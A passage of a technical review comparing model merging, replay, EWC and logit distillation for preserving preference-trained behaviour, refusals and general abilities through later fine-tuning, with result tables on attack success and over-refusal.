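A developer can also adjust the mixture during training. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, first train a specialist policy $\theta_i$ on each dataset $D_i$, as one would for merging. Instead of merging the specialists, they use them as targets for a general policy $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \max_i \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{z \in D_i} \max\{L(\theta,z) - L(\theta_i,z),\, 0\}$$

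Here $L(\theta, z)$ is the DPO loss on preference pair $z$. The inner difference is the general policy's excess loss, which is how far its loss exceeds the specialist's. Suppose the general policy has a loss of 0.60 on a coding pair and the coding specialist has 0.45, for an excess of 0.15. On a helpfulness pair, the general policy has 0.50 and the helpfulness specialist has 0.48, for an excess of 0.02. If these pairs are typical of their datasets, training shifts toward coding. Where the general policy already matches the specialist, the excess is zero and training doesn't target those pairs.

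Corrado and colleagues tested combinations of helpfulness, harmlessness and coding data. Their method beat ordinary pooling and an equal average of the specialists' weights in every experiment, and improved on pooling with uniform weights by up to 9.42 percent. The averaged model often did poorly on at least one task. They did not test more elaborate merges such as TSVM, so the result is mainly evidence against plain averaging. Their method also requires more training than merging, because it trains a general policy after all the specialists.

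### Why DPO updates may interfere less

Aakanksha and colleagues' merges kept safety better after DPO than after supervised training, and Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a possible reason. For small weight changes, adding an update $\tau$ changes the policy's margin between the winning and losing responses by roughly $\tau \cdot \Phi$, where

$$\Phi = \beta\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

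If two answers both begin "Ibuprofen and aspirin can", the gradients for those words are identical and cancel in preference training, leaving only the gradients from where the answers differ. In models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90 percent of the entries in $\Phi$ were close to zero. Supervised training imitates the whole preferred answer, so nothing cancels.

DPO also concentrates on difficult pairs, because its gradient shrinks on pairs the policy already gets right. In GPT-2 models trained for 1,000 passes over 1,000 pairs, the top tenth of pairs held about 11 percent of the total training weight at the start and 40 to 44 percent at the end. An update that depends on fewer pairs and fewer model weights is less likely to overlap with another. In GPT-2, interference between helpfulness and harmlessness data was 11 to 35 times lower under DPO than under supervised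 training.

Lower interference should also reduce forgetting in sequential training. But the approximation holds only for small changes, and Bhandari and colleagues found forgetting in their policies even when the old and new gradients were almost at right angles.

### Good scores can hide broken text

Merging can also make a model write worse. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) tested task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES on sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found local text degeneration (repetitive or incoherent passages) even in merged models whose overall performance seemed to have improved.

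The experiments included both interpolation and extrapolation. Extrapolation uses a merge coefficient above 1 to try to strengthen a preference by enlarging the weight change from training on it.

Multiple-choice benchmarks would miss this kind of failure because a model can pick the right option and still write badly. Most of Yang and colleagues' helpfulness tests check a short answer or whether code runs. Before releasing a merged policy, developers should also read long samples of its output or at least measure repetition.

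### Merging between rounds

*TPMM-DPO* moves from parallel to successive training, but the merged model never becomes the policy that users would see. It serves only as the reference model for the next round. The procedure is:

1. Train the policy with DPO and save it.
2. Have the policy write new answers, and have a separate reward model turn them into preference pairs.
3. Freeze all the policies saved so far and learn a weight $\alpha_t$ for each policy $\theta^{(t)}$.
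4. Use the merged model $\theta^* = \sum_t \alpha_t \theta^{(t)}$ as the reference for the next round of DPO.

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Step 3 chooses them by lowering

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_{\theta^*}(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\theta^*}(y_l \mid x)\big) + \lambda \sum_t \alpha_t \log \alpha_t$$

averaged over the preference pairs. The first term favours policies that prefer the winning responses. The second discourages putting all the weight on a single policy.

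The experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B with three rounds of DPO on 12,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. A tenth of the labels were deliberately reversed. GPT-4.1-nano compared the answers with those of the model before DPO. The table gives win rates in percent, and the last column uses prompts from UltraFeedback instead.

| Method | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
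| Iterative DPO, latest policy as reference | 61.5 | 59.7 | 51.1 |
| Plain average as reference | 62.4 | 63.7 | 57.2 |
| Learned merge as reference | 62.9 | 68.4 | 58.7 |

Of two other baselines, sDPO, which splits the data into stages, reached 61.8 percent, and rDPO, which corrects the loss for wrong labels, reached 65.9 percent. The paper gives one result for each. Without any reversed labels, the learned merge still had a higher win rate than ordinary iterative DPO in round three (70.8 versus 63.9 percent), so its benefit is not limited to noisy data. The advantage depends on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ was zero, the merging weights collapsed onto one policy and the win rate was 63.0 percent, slightly below that of the plain average.

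None of these numbers measures how well a model retained earlier preferences. Every round used helpfulness prompts and the same reward model to label new pairs, and the tests measured only overall quality at that point. A merged reference regularizes the model toward a blend of older policies, but like any DPO reference, it acts only on the current round's pairs.

An older scheme does put averaged weights into the policy itself. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, repeat three steps with reinforcement learning:

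1. Train several copies of the policy in parallel against one reward model. Each copy's KL penalty pulls it toward a moving average of its own weights, to which every training step adds 1 percent of the current weights.
2. Merge the copies' task vectors with SLERP.
3. Move the merged policy partway back toward the round's starting point, and begin the next round from there.

SLERP's arc matters here because task vectors can point in very different directions. The plain average of two task vectors of length 1 at right angles has length 0.71, while SLERP keeps the length at 1. With a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model, WARP achieved higher rewards at the same KL distance from the starting model, but it needed several reinforcement learning runs per round. WARP used the same reward model throughout, so it did not test what happens when each round brings new preferences. In that case, step 3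 would shorten the newest change and leave earlier ones intact, which might well limit forgetting.

### Merging datasets that arrive in order

A developer can adapt parallel merging to data that arrives over time by keeping the original model and each round's task vector. In each new round, the developer trains from the original model and merges the new task vector with the stored ones. If the merge is a plain average, the order of the datasets makes no difference.

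Yang and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary sequential DPO. They trained the sequential policy first on the helpfulness and honesty group, then on helpfulness and harmlessness, then on helpfulness alone. They recommend training the models to be merged separately, from the same starting point.

| Model | Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe replies | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
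| Llama-3 | After first dataset group | 59.9 | 56.0 | 90.9 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3 | After all three in sequence | 58.7 | 53.2 | 90.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3 | Plain average | 59.3 | 53.2 | 89.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3 | RESM merge | 59.7 | 54.5 | 89.3 | 75.3 |
| Mistral | After first dataset group | 41.2 | 61.3 | 78.7 | 77.2 |
| Mistral | After all three in sequence | 42.3 | 57.4 | 80.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral | Plain average | 42.5 | 59.2 | 78.0 | 81.4 |
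| Mistral | RESM merge | 43.2 | 59.2 | 79.9 | 87.7 |

Honesty, which only the first group targeted directly, fell by 2.8 points on Llama-3 and 3.9 on Mistral by the end of the sequence. RESM scored higher than the final sequential policy on both models, by a little under half of that loss, while the plain average helped only on Mistral. The honesty differences are again small enough to be chance. Both merges gave fewer safe replies than the sequential policy. RESM's Llama-3 results exactly match those of another merging method on seven of the eight helpfulness benchmarks, which suggests a copying error.

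Yang and colleagues compared merging only with unprotected sequential training, not with replay, EWC or a policy trained on the three groups pooled together. Their datasets were also fixed public collections. In production, later pairs usually compare answers written by the latest policy, which the original model might rarely produce. The original model could then learn less from those pairs than the latest policy would.

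## Which method best keeps safety behaviour through later training?

Replay kept refusals far better than EWC or merging in an experiment that tested all three on the same safety-trained model. Merging did better in other studies, which combined the fine-tuned model with one that still refused harmful requests, but those studies did not include logit distillation. In most of this work, the later training taught a task such as mathematics, so the results apply only partly to a second round of preference training.

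### Replay, EWC and merging side by side

Alssum and colleagues considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. After teaching Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, they fine-tuned it on 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 film-review sentences or 10,000 coding examples, none of them harmful. The methods that store old data had a buffer of safety examples equal to 5 percent of the task data, or 250 examples each for mathematics and film reviews and 500 for code.

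The table gives the attack success rate after each kind of training and the score on the new task, both in percent.

| Method | Maths: attacks | Maths: score | Sentiment: attacks | Sentiment: score | Code: attacks | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| MagMax merging | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
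| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |

Dark Experience Replay, the form of logit distillation described earlier, and two other methods that use stored safety examples, Refresh Learning and A-GEM, almost eliminated the damage. Refresh Learning replays the examples and adds a small unlearning step before each update so that the model does not memorize them. A-GEM is a version of Gradient Episodic Memory that needs less computation.

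After mathematics training, EWC protected refusals too weakly, and the model still complied with 44.8 percent of harmful requests. This fits the weakness of Fisher information discussed earlier, which gives a low importance score to refusals the model is nearly certain of. After coding training, EWC protected refusals much better but blocked most of the new learning, and the model solved only 14 of the benchmark's 164 problems, compared with 34 without protection.

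After mathematics training, about a third as many attacks succeeded against MagMax as against EWC, but MagMax also lost skill. It solved 24 coding problems, and its sentiment accuracy fell by five points on a test of 1,000 sentences. MagMax measures all changes from the pretrained model, which had not yet been trained to refuse, so scaling down the merged changes weakens the refusals along with the new skill.

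A-GEM's success is surprising, because Gradient Episodic Memory barely reduced forgetting in Li and colleagues' sequence of six preference datasets. A-GEM changes the update only when the old and new gradients conflict, and perhaps training on unrelated tasks conflicts with refusals more directly than one preference dataset conflicts with another.

Learning without Forgetting is a form of regularization that penalizes changes in the model's last hidden layer on the new task's data. It stores no safety examples and did far better than EWC, so EWC's results don't represent regularization as a whole.

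The comparison included only one merging method, MagMax, and no full retraining on the safety and task data together. The refusals also came from supervised training rather than preference pairs.

### EWC over four tasks

A longer sequence gave EWC a mixed result too. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on general instructions, mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, in that order. They averaged the attack success rate over the four stages and three random seeds:

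| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Random fifth of the new data | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Selected fifth of the new data | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

EWC halved the rate on Qwen2.5 but made little difference on the other two models. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama-3.1 did slightly worse with EWC (31.0 percent) than without it (27.8 percent). But EWC barely reduced task skill here, unlike in the coding experiment.

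The KL penalty on the model's outputs barely helped. Learning without Forgetting also compares outputs, or at least hidden states, on new data, so it may have worked in the other study because it used a stronger penalty or matched hidden states.

The best results in the table came from Bach and colleagues' own method, which needs no safety data. It selects a fifth of each batch, choosing examples with moderately sized gradients. The examples with the largest gradients damaged safety most. Many of them asked for very short answers, unlike the long replies a chat model normally gives. The study did not test replay or merging.

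### Fifty stored examples were nearly enough

Alssum and colleagues also tested what happens when a tenth of the customer's data teaches harmful behaviour. After training on mathematics, the attack success rate was 76.7 percent without protection, 16.6 percent with A-GEM and 2.3 percent with Dark Experience Replay. They did not run EWC or MagMax in this setting.

They then reduced the replay buffer. The rate was 2.3 percent with 250 stored safety examples, 2.4 percent with 150, and 3.5 percent with 50. The mathematics score did not fall. Fifty examples are only 1 percent of the task data, so storage is not much of an obstacle for a broad behaviour like refusing harmful requests.

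Replay also kept the attack success rate low, at 4.8 percent, when the share of harmful data rose to 30 percent. Learning without Forgetting did much worse, at 59.9 percent. In further mathematics experiments, Dark Experience Replay ended with attack success rates of 7.1 percent on Mistral-7B and 4.0 percent on Gemma-2B, compared with 83.7 and 78.8 percent without protection.

The study measured over-refusal only in the runs where a tenth of the data was harmful. Dark Experience Replay refused 14.4 percent of harmless but alarming prompts after training on mathematics, 8.9 percent after sentiment and 16.1 percent after code. Without protection, the model refused about 1 percent. Learning without Forgetting refused between 1.4 and 3.0 percent, and would be the better compromise if its attack success rates in these runs were reliable. However, they are identical to its rates without harmful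 data on all three tasks, while the other methods' rates changed, which suggests a copying error.

### Stored refusals and logit distillation do different things

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested logit distillation and training on stored answers separately. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to complete code, then to summarize German news, then to answer science questions, with 5,000 examples for each task.

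The buffer held 500 examples: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that sound alarming, with helpful answers. Some runs trained on the stored answers, some used logit distillation, and others used both or neither. The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders. Attack success is measured on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The refusal columns show over-refusal on two collections of harmless prompts, XSTest and the harder OR-Bench-Hard.

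| Training | Mistral: attacks | Mistral: XSTest refusals | Mistral: OR-Bench refusals | Llama: attacks | Llama: XSTest refusals | Llama: OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Stored answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Logit distillation | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
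| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

On Mistral, training on stored answers cut attack success 51.1 points below the original model but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard by 53.4 points. Logit distillation changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points, respectively. On Llama, stored answers lowered attack success by 4.6 points and raised over-refusal by 4.8, while distillation changed them by 0.9 and 2.5. Llama already refused most of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, so its over-refusal had little room to rise. The effect is clearer on XSTest, where Llama's over-refusal rose from 4.8 to 24.9 percent with stored answers but was 4.5 percent with distillation.

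Distillation also copies the old model's mistakes, so the distilled Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, much like the original. Dark Experience Replay looked much safer in Alssum and colleagues' experiment because it copied a model that had just been through dedicated safety training.

The stored answers came from a public dataset, not from the data that originally aligned these models. Training on them was therefore as much new safety training as replay, which explains how it could make both models refuse more than they had at the start. Distillation is better for a developer who only wants to keep the old model's behaviour.

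Lower over-refusal can be a sign of forgetting as well as of improvement. Training on the tasks alone reduced Llama's over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 72.4 to 11.1 percent, but attack success rose from 5.8 to 38.3 percent in the same runs because the model had become more willing to answer almost anything.

### How much over-refusal is worth accepting?

The answer depends on the requests a model receives and on how bad each error is. Let $N$ be the number of harmless but alarming requests for every harmful one, and let $c$ be the cost of one harmful answer, counted in wrongful refusals. Switching from one method to another that refuses more is worthwhile if

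$$c \times (\text{fall in attack success}) > N \times (\text{rise in over-refusal})$$

Suppose there are 20 such harmless requests for every harmful one, and that XSTest and HarmBench represent the two kinds of request well. On Mistral, switching from distillation to stored answers lowers attack success by 45.7 points and raises over-refusal by 20.1 points. The switch is worthwhile if a harmful answer is at least nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. On Llama, attack success falls by only 3.7 points while over-refusal rises by 20.4, so a harmful answer would have to be about 110 times as bad.

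The contents of the buffer also affect the balance between over-refusal and attack success. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried an even split of harmful and harmless prompts on Mistral, using both kinds of replay and two task orders. In one order, over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 58.8 to 48.0 percent, while attack success rose from 8.3 to 13.8 percent. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6 to 50.0 percent, while attack success rose from 6.7 to 7.9 percent. Adding harmless examples therefore reduced over-refusal but did not remove the trade-off.

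Without replay, safety depended heavily on task order. Across six orders, Llama's final attack success rate ranged from 19.6 to 52.1 percent and was highest when science questions came last. With both kinds of replay, it stayed between 0.8 and 2.1 percent. Scores on the new tasks were similar with and without replay, so they would not have revealed these differences in safety or over-refusal.

### Staying close to the old model is not the same as staying safe

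Regularization and merging are both meant to preserve behaviour by keeping the new model close to an old one. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured one kind of closeness by checking how far training had turned a model's "refusal direction", which is the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A similarity of 1 between the directions before and after training means that the direction did not turn.

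On Mistral, the similarity to the original direction was 0.98 after distillation, 0.72 after training on stored answers and 0.74 after training on the tasks alone. The last two models had almost the same similarity, but one complied with 1 percent of harmful requests and the other with 70 percent. This measure therefore cannot replace testing the model's answers.

The study also uses "merging" in a different sense, to mean adding each task's whole LoRA adapter to the model before training a new adapter on the next task. This only stores the result of ordinary sequential training. It corresponds to a merge coefficient of 1, so it does not move the weights back toward an older model and does not test whether merging reduces forgetting.

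### Merging with the model from before fine-tuning

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) made an early case for merging in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They interpolated between a chat model and its fine-tuned version, choosing the merge coefficient based on the score on the new task. The method needs no safety data.

Their best result was on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on doctor-patient conversations. That training had raised the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, from zero to 30.1 percent, and merging lowered it to 0.3 percent. On a second set, HEx-PHI, merging lowered the rate from 38.9 to 4.1 percent. Merging did not make the model's medical answers less similar to the reference answers.

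Results on HEx-PHI were weaker for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Merging reduced attack success from 17.9 to 12.3 percent after reasoning training, but only from 12.4 to 11.1 percent after medical training. After training on software tool use, merging raised it from 8.1 to 9.4 percent. The original Qwen model had an attack success rate of 9.1 percent, so merging with it was unlikely to help much.

The choice of coefficient may have been partly lucky. After medical training on Llama, a SLERP merge had an AdvBench attack success rate of 5.8 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for plain interpolation. The two methods follow almost the same path between such similar models, so the gap probably comes from different coefficients. The coefficient that gives the best medical answers may not be the safest. Farn and colleagues compared merging only with dropout and weight decay, two general training techniques,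 and did not measure over-refusal.

Merging can preserve a safety norm only if the other model already follows it. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its pretrained version. The merged models' safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell toward the pretrained models' level. In sequential preference training, a developer should therefore merge with a model saved after the round that taught the norm.

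### A merge that changes only some layers

Plain interpolation also moves back layers that learned the new task without harming safety. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, tried to change only the harmful layers:

1. Fine-tune the chat model on the new task with LoRA adapters.
2. Train a second set of adapters on 100 to 2,500 safety examples.
3. Subtract the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's to estimate what alignment changed in each layer.
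4. Measure how well each layer's new update agrees with that change.
5. Where agreement is below a threshold, blend the task adapter with the safety adapter. Leave the other layers alone.

They tested four chat models after training on mathematics or biomedical questions. The table shows results for two of the models after mathematics training, and the average over all eight runs. "Harmful" is the percentage of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

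| Method | Llama-3.1: harmful | Llama-3.1: maths | Qwen-2.5: harmful | Qwen-2.5: maths | Average harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.3 | 73.8 | 14.2 | 54.6 | 12.2 |
| No protection | 28.3 | 78.2 | 22.1 | 77.0 | 23.2 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 12.5 | 77.4 | 12.5 | 77.8 | 12.0 |
| Plain merge with original | 13.5 | 77.1 | 17.7 | 65.7 | 14.1 |
| SafeMERGE | 8.8 | 78.5 | 10.1 | 78.4 | 8.9 |

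SafeMERGE led to fewer harmful answers than mixing safety examples into the training data in seven of the eight runs, and the two methods tied in the other. It also kept the new skill, whereas the plain merge lowered Qwen-2.5's mathematics score by 11 points. This is the strongest evidence here that merging can compete with a simple form of replay.

SafeMERGE is not evidence for merging without safety data, because its second set of adapters learned from safety examples. It made most of the models safer than they were originally, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did by training on stored refusals. This raises the same worry about over-refusal, which Djuhera and colleagues do not measure in their main results. Their tests of general knowledge and instruction-following would probably not detect it, since few of the prompts look dangerous.

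SafeMERGE's advantage over mixing in safety examples also does not show that it would beat logit distillation. In Alssum and colleagues' runs with harmful data, Dark Experience Replay, which uses logit distillation, also had lower attack success than mixing in safety examples, by 2.3 to 5.8 percent after training on mathematics. SafeMERGE and Dark Experience Replay were tested under different conditions.

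### Merging works better on mild damage

The amount of safety that weight arithmetic can restore depends on how much the model has lost. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model with DPO on HH-RLHF, then subtracted the original chat model's weights from the trained model's to get a safety task vector. They added this vector to models that had lost refusals during later training. The safety behaviour here came from preference pairs, but the later data was still ordinary task data.

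They compared this repair with repeating the fine-tuning from the original chat model under a constraint that protects safety. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, averaged over seven tests.

| Model and later training | Original | After training | Task vector added | Training repeated with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 |
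| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 |

The task vector was enough after mathematics training, which had done little damage. In the other three cases it recovered much of the loss, but the repaired model still scored below the original and well below constrained training. The repair may be worth trying first because it takes seconds, while constrained training takes hours. These results come from single runs. The average also does not count over-refusal, so refusal rates above the original model's are not necessarily an improvement.

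A medical example shows how much the strength of a merge matters. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations, and its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0 to 57.5 percent. SafeMERGE raised it to 72.0 percent in about four seconds without lowering the score on medical exam questions. Adding the task vector at a fifth of its full size also raised the refusal rate to 72.0 percent, but adding it at full size cut the rate to 13.5 percent and the medical score from 50.6 to 20.7 percent.

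## Does merging beat replay when broad abilities are at stake?

Merging beat replay in the 2023 study that first made the case for it, but later experiments do not show a general advantage. When models were trained on legal or German text, merging preserved test accuracy almost as well as replay in most cases, but it was much worse at preserving the ability to predict ordinary text. In a study of speech training, replay did much better than merging. Only the 2023 study used preference training, and all of these experiments measured general abilities rather than whether models kept norms learned earlier.

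### Where the claim comes from

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the alignment tax, meaning the abilities a language model loses through alignment, on OpenLLaMA-3B, which has three billion parameters. They chose this model partly because its pretraining data is public, so they could test replay.

They first taught the model to follow instructions, then aligned it with preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main method was rejection sampling, which repeats three steps:

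1. The policy writes 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts.
2. A reward model picks the best response to each prompt.
3. The policy trains to imitate the winners.

Lin and colleagues tracked performance on common-sense questions, reading comprehension, and French-to-English translation. As the reward rose, reading and translation got steadily worse. Common sense improved at first and then declined too.

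They compared several ways to limit the damage, including stopping early, penalizing weight changes, training LoRA adapters, and distilling the outputs of the pre-alignment model. For merging, they simply interpolated between the models before and after alignment. Every method has a setting that trades reward against retained ability, so they varied the settings and compared the resulting curves. Interpolation gave a better trade-off than nearly all the other methods. In a separate test with PPO, it also beat KL penalties of three different strengths.

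This is good evidence against simple penalties, but not against more selective ones. The weight penalties were L1 and L2, which penalize the absolute and squared sizes of the changes and treat every weight alike. EWC was not tested. The distillation penalty compared outputs on the alignment data, so logit distillation on stored examples of the old abilities was not tested either.

### Why replay lost

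Lin and colleagues tested replay by mixing random pretraining text into the alignment data, in amounts from a quarter to four times the size of that data. Replay did better than merging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation.

They attribute this to the replayed text covering too little of what the model had learned. They put the coverage at about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data in one place and 0.03 percent in another. Based on their token counts, it should be about 0.13 percent, since four times 400 million tokens is 1.6 billion, out of 1.2 trillion. Even at that size, a random sample could easily contain too little French to preserve translation.

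A mismatch between the replayed text and the tests may also have contributed. Lin and colleagues measured losses in ability relative to the instruction-trained model, and merging moved the weights back toward that same model. Replay used raw pretraining text, which would do little to rehearse what the model had learned from instruction training.

### Merging some layers more than others

Lin and colleagues explain merging's success with a simplified classifier. Suppose two models each rely on $n$ features of the input, of which they share $n_o$, and every feature sometimes fails. If the models perform similar tasks, their average is as accurate as a single model with

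$$\frac{2n^2}{n+n_o}$$

features. Two models with ten features each and none in common act like one model with 20. If they share all ten, averaging gains nothing. Averaging also gains nothing if the tasks are unrelated, because one model's features are then no use for the other's task.

"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" argues that the early layers of a language model do similar work for many tasks, such as representing words, so averaging should help most there. The paper tests this by dividing the model's 26 layers into three blocks and interpolating one block at a time. Interpolating the early block improved both the reward and the older abilities. The same happened in models aligned with DPO and PPO.

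This led to a variant called heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each of three blocks its own merge coefficient. The developer fixes the average of the coefficients, then chooses the individual values that maximize the merged model's likelihood of producing a set of about 2,000 high-reward answers written by the aligned model. With an average of 0.4, the coefficients might be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The variant beat interpolation with a single coefficient. Six or nine blocks did slightly worse than three, probably because the extra coefficients overfitted the reward.

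The method also worked on Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model trained with DPO. The merged model's win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 8.1 to 9.3 percent, and its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9. For Zephyr-7B-Gemma, the win rate hardly changed (11.3 to 11.5 percent), while the reading score rose from 41.2 to 42.5. Both merged models were compared with their unmerged versions, so these results do not show how replay would have done at this size.

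Lin and colleagues recommend a merge coefficient of 0.2, which they say reduces the alignment tax without reducing alignment performance. Under their formula, this setting keeps only a fifth of the weight change from alignment. It would be surprising if that didn't reduce alignment performance, so 0.2 may instead be the older model's share. Developers have good reason to test the coefficient on their own models before relying on it.

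### A study in which merging failed

Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model that loses one fact and gains another keeps the same average. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and the reverse.

Some of these changes are luck. If accuracy on questions with $k$ options is $a$ before training and $b$ afterwards, the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is roughly

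$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b)$$

For example, if accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 percent, lucky guesses account for losses on about 2 percent of the questions, which Harmon and colleagues subtract. By their measure, instruction training made the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lose correct answers on 10.8 percent of questions and gain them on 11.4 percent, so its average barely moved. Lin and colleagues used average scores, which could hide similar offsetting losses and gains.

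Harmon and colleagues then merged three seven-billion-parameter models with the checkpoints they were trained from. They used linear interpolation and SLERP, giving the older model a share of either 20 or 80 percent.

Merging gave poor results for two of the three models. Qwen2.5-Coder had lost correct answers on 7.6 percent of questions during its training on code. Merging it with the original Qwen2.5 should have restored some of them, but the merged models did worse than the original on many questions. They also lost the coding model's correct answers on 6.1 to 13.9 percent of questions. Merges with OpenThinker3, a model trained to reason at length, often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer. Merging produced a small overall gain for an earlier model, OpenThinker, though it still lost some correct answers.

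Harmon and colleagues suggest that the weights had moved further apart than is usual in merging studies. They also note that they merged only two checkpoints at a time, while other studies often merge eight or more. They did not test replay in these experiments, so their results show that merging can fail but not that replay would have done better.

### Replay won easily in speech training

Hsiao, Lu and colleagues compared merging and replay directly in *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training* (Interspeech 2025). They trained a Llama text model to transcribe speech, then to produce it, then to answer spoken questions. For replay, they added random examples from each earlier dataset, equal in number to 0.5 percent of the new dataset. They also replayed text instructions and answers generated by a related Llama model, in place of the original training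 data.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first four score columns show old abilities, tested with text alone. The last shows the new ability, tested with the same questions as the first score column, but spoken. The answers are still in text.

| Method | LLaMA-Questions | WebQuestions | Trivia | Following instructions | Spoken questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.0 | 61.5 | 78.9 | 67.1 | – |
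| No protection | 14.3 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Linear merge | 19.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| TIES merge | 12.7 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 10.9 | 6.3 |
| DARE merge | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Replay | 66.3 | 55.2 | 66.4 | 47.5 | 50.3 |

Replay preserved most of the model's knowledge and also improved the new skill, answering spoken questions. That skill depends on the old knowledge, so forgetting had damaged both. The replayed text also came from the same collection as the spoken questions, which probably helped.

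Merging had little chance to succeed in this experiment. Hsiao and colleagues gave the final model 90 percent of the weight in every merge, and the original model had only 2 percent in the linear merge. They tried only one setting per method. Moving the final model slightly back toward the old one did not repair severe forgetting, but moving it further might have worked better.

### A closer comparison on legal and German text

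Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested replay and merging at several strengths in *Replay on Demand*. They continued pretraining Nemotron and Qwen3.5 models on legal or German text, with three fixed shares of replay. They also trained models without replay and merged them with the originals by interpolation, using coefficients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

The fairest comparison is between models that learned the new text equally well, so the table compares the merge that used a coefficient of 0.8 to the replay run with the closest loss on that text. The accuracy column gives the average fall, in percentage points, across tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and other languages.

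| Model and new text | Method | Loss on new text | Rise in loss on general text | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-12B, legal | 20% replay | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Nemotron-12B, legal | Merge | 0.970 | 0.390 | 6.4 |
| Nemotron-12B, German | 32% replay | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron-12B, German | Merge | 1.815 | 0.289 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, legal | 10% replay | 0.988 | 0.075 | 7.0 |
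| Qwen3.5-9B, legal | Merge | 0.986 | 0.412 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, German | 32% replay | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, German | Merge | 1.809 | 0.292 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, German | 32% replay | 1.878 | 0.020 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, German | Merge | 1.876 | 0.374 | 12.2 |

Merging's accuracy was only slightly lower than replay's in four of the five cases. Each result comes from a single run, so gaps of around a point may be noise. Without any protection, accuracy fell by 9.6 to 19.7 points, and merging reduced that loss substantially.

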